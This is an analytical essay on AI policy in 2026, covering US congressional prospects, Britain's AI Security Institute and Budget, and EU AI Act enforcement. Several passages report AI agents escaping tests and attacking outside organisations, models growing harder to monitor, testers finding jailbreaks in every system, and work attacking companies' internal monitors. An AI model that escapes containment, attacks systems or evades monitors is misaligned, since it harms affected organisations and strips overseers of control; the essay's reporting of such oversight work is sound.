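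The industry's money did not buy much in close races. American Mission, the part of Leading the Future that supports Republicans, spent over $2 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote. It also lost two House races in which it had spent more than $500,000 each. Public First, a group on the other side of the regulation fight, overstated the damage when it called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign, a comment reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Republicans were losing all over the country, and Leading the Future had put most of its money behind candidates of both parties who were expected to win. Many of them did, and will sit in the Congress that decides on preemption.

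Most Americans favour AI safety rules, according to polling cited by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down. In one poll, four in five Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep such rules even if they slow development. In another, 67 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Wiblin gives neither the full wording nor the dates, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The first question is more informative than one that simply asks whether people like safety, because it includes a drawback, slower development.

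### What Congress can pass

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would require two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the December figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to reach that threshold.

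Four Republican votes in the Senate look attainable. Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy have all led efforts on AI there, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes. Winning the eleven Republicans needed to override a veto is much harder if the president is calling each of them to object. To win that many, a bill may have to drop its binding provisions, which Trump dislikes most.

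Trahan already faces a trade-off between a stronger bill and bipartisan support. Her revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build more capable ones. Obernolte, the Republican whose support makes the bill bipartisan, hasn't signed on to the changes, and she may proceed without him, according to a Politico story summarised by Lau and colleagues.

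Controls on chip exports have the widest support. Members of both parties want to put them in the annual defence bill, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have backed the idea. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the defence bill because a president who vetoes it holds up the military's budget. Wiblin would use the same kind of bill to fund CAISI properly. He also sees signs of wide support for whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reporting and "kill switches", though he is less sure of these.

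However, votes for export controls are weak evidence that Congress would pass a safety law that could make OpenAI or Anthropic delay a model. The controls restrict what China can buy, and they cost American companies little, apart from those that sell chips.

The new majority can also investigate without the president's signature. House and Senate committees can hold hearings, demand documents and compel company staff to testify under oath. That could bring out facts about incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which the companies have so far disclosed on their own terms. Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work from their committees.

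Members of both parties launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation in November, and it already has more than two dozen members. But when Fiefia, Schruers and Butler spoke at the same event on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive.

### Companies that ask for rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to coordinate and asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" their talks through a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said the same day that they agreed.

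Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported.

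Whatever the court decides, the suit shows a weakness in the administration's voluntary approach. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, and companies that agree to slow down together risk being sued. A statute that applied to all of them would solve both problems.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would welcome "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five requirements he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

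- They would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before its release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of an employee.
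- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could halt training or deployment if a company fell short.

He also wanted federal law to be a floor in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they followed the rules. These proposals go far beyond SB 53. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. It would give people time to study a model before it helped design the next one.

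Anthropic said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside the company can confirm the delay, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, and that it kept releasing products throughout. The essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. These are fair reasons to give Anthropic little credit for the pause, but they are weaker objections to the proposed law, because outside inspectors could check claims that the public cannot.

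Companies can also call for regulation in order to shape it. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, thinks some industry leaders want rules that don't do "too much" and will fund both parties to get them. OpenAI's top leaders are divided. Altman endorses federal safety requirements, while Brockman has funded the network that campaigns for a national framework on the industry's terms.

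### Who speaks for Washington

Events in 2026 suggest that "Washington" is several actors with different powers. The president decides whether to enforce the Accord, block a model or license a chip sale. From January, his opponents will run the committees that question the companies and write the budgets. Much of the binding law on frontier developers comes from the states, and the administration has not yet found a lawful way to stop it.

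For a new federal safety law, though, the president's position matters more than all the others unless a quarter of Republican senators and nearly a fifth of House Republicans break with him. His position also matters most for a treaty, because only a president can put one before the Senate. Foreign governments can learn from California's incident reports and find allies in Congress, but until January 2029 they are unlikely to get a binding American commitment that Trump does not want.

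## Why is Britain spending more on AI safety without regulating frontier developers?

A safety law would not face the same obstacles in Britain as in Washington. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and no president can veto its bills. The government had not introduced such a bill by December 2025, as a contributor complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and it still had not a year later. Instead, it has increased spending on AISI, whose testing gives ministers expertise and some influence abroad at little political risk. A law could put off investors, strain relations with the American companies AISI depends on, and annoy the Trump administration.

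### How AISI gets to see the models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, looks for AI capabilities that could cause severe and widespread harm. It lists criminal misuse of AI as a concern, along with the cyber, scientific and loss-of-control risks it was already testing for in 2024. It had about £66 million a year before the autumn Budget and more than 100 technical staff. It also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

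Companies have a practical reason to let a government test their models. When it founded the institute, the UK government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an examiner can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work without knowing what working instructions look like. Few companies have staff with that knowledge, and most governments would prefer that companies not have it.

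Testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found rapid gains in models' cyber skills. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI estimated that year that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, and the strongest models released since have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

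AISI also tries to break models' safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker, and the testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

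Some of this work goes beyond testing finished products. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch the companies' own AI agents misbehaving. The Hugging Face breach earlier that month showed why such monitors matter. Outsiders can test them only if the companies cooperate.

Companies can also refuse to give AISI access to their models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson didn't contradict the report, but replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. AISI had helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 a few months earlier. If the report is right,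 Anthropic let AISI test one model and withheld another within a single summer, without breaking any British law.

Testers need less permission for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI and its American counterpart CAISSI, then still called CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. In June the White House reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing, but AISI listed this government-only evaluation among its own publications in July, so at least one of the centre's findings still reached the public.

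AISI has had its present name since February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, where the models' own security flaws would be a danger.

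The new name probably changed the institute's image more than its research. AISI's mandate had covered only advanced AI from the start, so it gave up little by leaving bias to others. Kyle also kept how AI could undermine human control on its agenda, and AISI wrote to the prime minister about that subject in November 2026.

### What the autumn Budget paid for

The chancellor, John Healey, announced new money for AI security on 24 October 2026, a few days before his Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives four main items:

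- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures;
- an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing, research and technical standards;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
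- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to defend against attacks.

These add up to £415 million, the figure in *Budget Bytes* by the industry association techUK. The Prime Minister's Office cites £500 million, which may include items that techUK left out. On either total, most of the package pays for defences against misuse, and less than a third goes to AISI.

£120 million is still a large sum for an institute of AISI's size. The yearly increase depends on how many years the money covers. If it covers three, for example, AISI's annual budget would rise by about 60 per cent.

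OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the laboratory's public funding, although credits usually cost a company less to provide than their face value. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London biology company, are also partners.

The credits don't directly compromise AISI, because they go to a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats rather than judge whether its donors' models are safe to release. But the laboratory will find it hard to switch if it builds its methods around two companies' models, and a minister who drafts a law on frontier developers will be regulating donors to a flagship government project. The government would be freer if the companies committed credits for a fixed number of years than if they could cancel at will.

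AISI's need for access to the companies' models is the greater threat to its independence. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result, or publishes it too soon, may lose access to the next model. AISI has published some unwelcome findings, such as the jailbreaks, so there is no sign that it simply protects the companies. But outsiders can't see what it has toned down or left out.

The movement of people between government and industry raises a similar concern. After the Hugging Face breach, a committee letter published by the UK Parliament objected that Matt Clifford, who chairs a government research agency and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying role.

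The industry wanted AISI to have more money. techUK had asked for it in its Budget submission and called the funding a "welcome win" that would give Britain more credibility abroad. Good testing helps careful companies too, so the industry's support doesn't make the spending suspect, but it does suggest that the industry is comfortable with a better-funded tester without powers. The plan for private firms to check AI systems, which techUK is helping to deliver, got no dedicated funding, although independent checking is one of the principles Burnham wants other countries to accept.

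### AISI's warning about AI that builds AI

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to develop their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, and published all four pages the same afternoon.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a longer paper that it issued with the letter, distinguishes the automation of AI research, which is already under way, from recursive self-improvement, which needs no human intervention. AI agents now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The worry is a feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more research and the research produces more capable AI.

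The directors expressed unusual doubt about their letter's central claim. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read out that companies' use of AI to build new models appeared to be speeding up development, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were more certain about the limits of current safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

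The fullest press account of the evidence, by the business magazine Inc. Russia, gives these figures from the two leading American companies:

- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of its research work involved substantial use of AI.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, compared with about half a working day at the start of the year.
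- In September the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, at the prices customers are charged and leaving out the researchers' shares.

These numbers are good evidence that companies have handed over a lot of research work in a short time, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI itself is improving. Six days of agent work might include five days of failed experiments, and a high bill measures how much computing a company used, which may have little to do with what it learned. Anthropic had not found any fully autonomous process for developing new models. Most of the figures also come from the companies themselves, as the letter acknowledged.

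They also gave reasons why progress might slow. Companies could run short of computing power or new training data, and AI systems may remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results without help. If one of these stages still needs people, speeding up the others will achieve less than you would expect from the raw numbers, because work will pile up at that stage.

Automating even part of AI development is a reason for concern. If agents write more code and run more experiments than a company's staff can check, the company will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Self-improvement may also start before there is evidence of it, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed Politico's report on the letter.

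This is awkward for an institute best known for testing models before release. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. If a model had already passed a problem on to its successor, a test shortly before release would come too late.

AISI's response is to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing the risks. But according to Inc. Russia, the letter also warned that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't verify whether they keep to their own limits. Voluntary standards can improve the practice of companies that want to follow them, but they can't give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory without the company's consent.

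### How Burnham changed his mind

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Burnham has more or less confirmed this. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

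The minister was Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham credited with raising the whole government's understanding of AI. Politico called him the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander" and noted his good standing with the technology industry. AISI had another route to Downing Street through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who AISI says has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

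Outside pressure on the government grew in September. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about Anthropic's reported refusal to share its model. Burnham replied fairly mildly, agreeing that AI posed risks to national security but saying it could also help keep the country safer.

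Healey then announced the Budget money in October. That was before the events of late November, so they can't explain the spending, though some commentators have since given them most of the credit for Burnham's conversion. By the time of Healey's announcement, Narayan had been in the Cabinet for at least six weeks, and techUK had made its case for AISI. A parliamentary report on AI safety followed in mid-November. Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI on 30 November, thought the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles.

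The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, happened in the last full week of November. The department took services offline as a precaution. Burnham told MPs that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. The attackers are still unidentified. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government.

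Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the increase may have been from a small number. Officials will probably also find more signs of AI if they are looking for them after a year of well-publicised incidents. The centre has separately warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

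On 28 November Burnham spoke to Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AISI's letter reached him the next day. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July.

Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. The two events probably did bring forward the committee and the speech, but they concern different dangers. Better cyber defences would help to stop attacks like the one on the DWP, but they would not help with the danger described in the letter, which is that companies could lose control of systems they are building. If a prime minister responds to both at once, cyber defence may get most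 of the money, as it did in the Budget.

### Why no frontier AI bill has followed

Growth policy is the best-documented reason. In the speech that renamed the institute, Kyle promised to "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented AI as a way out of slow growth, stagnant productivity and high taxes. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was also determined to harness AI. Healey's Budget package of more than £700 million covered security but also funded British AI companies, chip design and the use of AI in public services. The LabourList writer, who supports a law, blamed the delay on competing priorities.

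In Britain, as in America, a law limited to frontier companies would spare nearly every other business. But ministers want those few companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, and even a narrow law risks offending them. Even so, the promise to make safety commitments compulsory survived for a while. In a 2025 brief calling for an independent AI regulator, the campaign group ControlAI recalled that Kyle had said Labour would work towards this.

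Britain's dependence on American companies makes the choice harder. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed how exposed foreign users are to losing access. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said when the Treasury announced the Budget money, but the same announcement included the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The extra £60 million for investing in British AI companies is modest by world standards, as techUK noted.

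A government in that position has reason to avoid quarrelling with the companies or the White House. The evidence that relations with Washington held back the bill is circumstantial. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, and Kyle dropped the word "Safety" from the institute's name a few days later. Both decisions suited an administration that disliked talk of AI safety. But Kyle gave other reasons for the new name, and a government keen on growth might have made the same choices under a different American president.

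Officially, the government still wants an international agreement before it regulates frontier developers. There is some logic to this, since most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and a British law couldn't stop those companies from training a dangerous model abroad. Strict rules in Britain alone might only delay new models for British users.

But Burnham himself told MPs that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, where he hopes to agree the Manchester Compact. If domestic law has to wait for that agreement, Britain may have no binding rules for frontier developers before 2028. Britain also has some power over these developers on its own, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and companies that sell to British customers have a reason to comply with British conditions. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro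 that the government should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here".

Parliament has been pressing for more regulation. On 14 September 2026 its Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI policy update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI. The committee that wrote to ministers about the Hugging Face breach asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether they were considering new legal requirements.

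The human rights committee wanted a much broader bill than the manifesto had promised. It would cover many uses of AI and affect employers, public bodies and thousands of other organisations. It would also take longer to write and give more people a reason to oppose it. The manifesto's promise concerned only a handful of developers, so the difficulty of a comprehensive bill is a poor excuse for not keeping it.

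On 30 November, Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglect security will face larger fines. The government also plans an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services, so the bill won't automatically cover a department like the DWP.

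These duties fall mainly on organisations that attackers might target. A hospital would have to report a serious attack, but the bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, wouldn't require an AI developer to report that its model had escaped from a test, or to hand a new model to AISI. The bill is a sensible response to the DWP attack, but it does little about the danger AISI described in its letter.

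A much narrower law could deal with part of that danger by requiring developers above a certain size to give AISI access before they release a model or use it to build the next one, and to report serious incidents. The LabourList article proposes going further by making AISI the regulator and banning the pursuit of superintelligence. If the institute had such powers, companies that now share problems with its scientists might start dealing with it through lawyers instead. The government could avoid some of this by leaving testing to AISI and giving enforcement to another body.

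Even the narrow version would upset some companies, and an American developer could respond by delaying its British launch. But AISI would no longer have to rely on voluntary access. Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer can refuse to show AISI its next model, and Burnham can do little more than appeal to its chief executive.

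## Why is the European Union enforcing one part of its AI law and delaying another?

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission legal powers over frontier developers that Britain's AISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents, test a company's model and fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Yet a week earlier the EU had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses by a year or more, mainly for practical reasons. Those rules depend on technical standards that weren't ready and on national authorities that some member states had been slow to appoint. To enforce the rules on AI models, the Commission needed only one office to supervise a few dozen companies.

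### Rules for models and rules for uses

The rules on models cover general-purpose AI, which people can adapt to many tasks. Under Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model has to document it, tell companies that build products on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

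Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because their models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control. Developers must evaluate these models, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties still apply if a model is released under an open licence, as the news site Arab48 explained. They also apply to developers based abroad, because the rules bind anyone who places a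 model on the EU market, even free of charge.

The high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of which model is used. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides these uses into sensitive ones, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration control, and those where AI serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

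If a software company uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, OpenAI has to meet the duties for models and the software company has to meet the high-risk duties. Delaying the high-risk duties therefore does little to relax control of frontier developers, but it leaves job applicants without protections they were due to get in August 2026.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice on complying with the rules for models. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models. Under it, developers send the Commission's AI Office a framework for managing the risks and a report on the model, which officials can use to check whether developers are meeting their general duty to manage risk.

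OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the code. Meta is the most notable Western company that hasn't, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. This is the main difference from the White House Accord, which places no duty on a company that declines to sign.

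### What the Commission can do to a company

Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, order the company to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. AISI had already tested Mythos without any legal powers. A good working relationship can apparently get a government access to a model sooner than a law can, though the law matters more once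 a company refuses.

The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, which reported revenue of about $282 billion for its financial year to June 2025, the maximum would be about $8.5 billion. An actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and could be far smaller. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly.

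The 7 per cent maximum fine that some press reports cite applies to a different part of the Act, its bans on practices such as manipulative AI.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives it as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

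The Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20, according to Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, whether outsiders evaluate them and how companies monitor their use. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, which suggests it wanted to change companies' practice as well as learn about it.

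OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the public knew, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November, the Commission asked the companies more specific questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

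On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had fined no developer and was still at the first stage of enforcement.

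That is quick compared with competition cases, which often take years, but slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. The AI Office has limited capacity to go faster. It has more than 140 staff, but its safety unit is small, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, although it has no law to enforce.

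A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission, which also plans to use specialist AI safety firms and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies. But the Commission still accepts much of what companies report without checking it. In November the Future Society and other campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to fund the means to verify companies' claims about their computing use and test results.

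People also disagree about how to use such a small staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement shouldn't be "headline-driven" or deal only with cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. She has a point about the law, but national authorities will share the work on discrimination and privacy, while only the AI Office can enforce the duties on frontier models.

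### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The outcome of any case against OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents.

Bloomberg's sources instead said the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their own internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

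The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a duty to guard against loss of control would be odd if it began only after the riskiest experiments were over. But the exemption must have some effect too, so the Commission will probably have a stronger case over a model that was already on sale in Europe when it broke out than over models still in development, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face breach. The timing may also be a problem. Both companies disclosed their incidents in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

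If the companies win this argument, the EU's law will apply in full only once a model reaches the market. Companies could then run their most dangerous tests, and use unreleased models to build new ones, with little European supervision.

### Why the high-risk rules had to wait

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. It moved the rules on sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies will still have to meet the same requirements, although smaller ones get some relief from paperwork.

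When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it tied the starting date to the availability of standards and guidance. The rules on sensitive uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and the rules on products after 12 months, according to BDO Malta's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026). The proposal also set the latest dates on which the rules could start, and the final law turned these into fixed starting dates. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules can't start earlier if the standards are finished early.

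Lack of preparation is the best-documented reason for the delay. Announcing it, Virkkunen said the EU was not "backing down from the rules" but wanted the standards and guidelines in place first. An official would be expected to defend a delay this way, but others described the same problem. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* also attributes the delay to missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reported that the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the delay inevitable because the August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet.

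Competitiveness was also an official goal of the Omnibus. French president Emmanuel Macron warned in 2025 that Europe might end up with the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. Large American and European technology companies lobbied for easier rules, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The member states' governments backed the delay in March 2026, and the European Parliament approved it in June. Because the Commission, the governments and a majority of parliamentarians all supported the delay, it is hard to single out any one lobby as decisive.

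The American role in the delay is less clear. There is no good public evidence that an American trade threat caused it, though it is reasonable to suspect that fear of trade retaliation played a part. TRT World mentions that Washington had raised concerns about cross-border innovation and AI training. The Trump administration has also attacked the EU's digital rules when they affect American companies, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, expected it to treat enforcement of the AI Act the same way.

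The EU postponed duties that fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as American companies, but not the duties on frontier models, which fall most directly on American companies. This also counts against the explanation that it mainly wanted to placate Washington. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

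### The Commission's debate over tougher rules

Five weeks after the Omnibus took effect, the Commission was discussing whether to make the law stricter. Von der Leyen met senior officials on 4 September to prepare her annual speech on the EU's priorities, and AI dominated the meeting. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, presented ways AI could help the economy. Others raised the growing risks, according to Antena 3.

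In her speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said Europe had to address AI's risks to benefit from it. But the Commission was worried about the consequences of acting alone and had not yet decided whether to tighten the law.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, then said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Other members proposed adding rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

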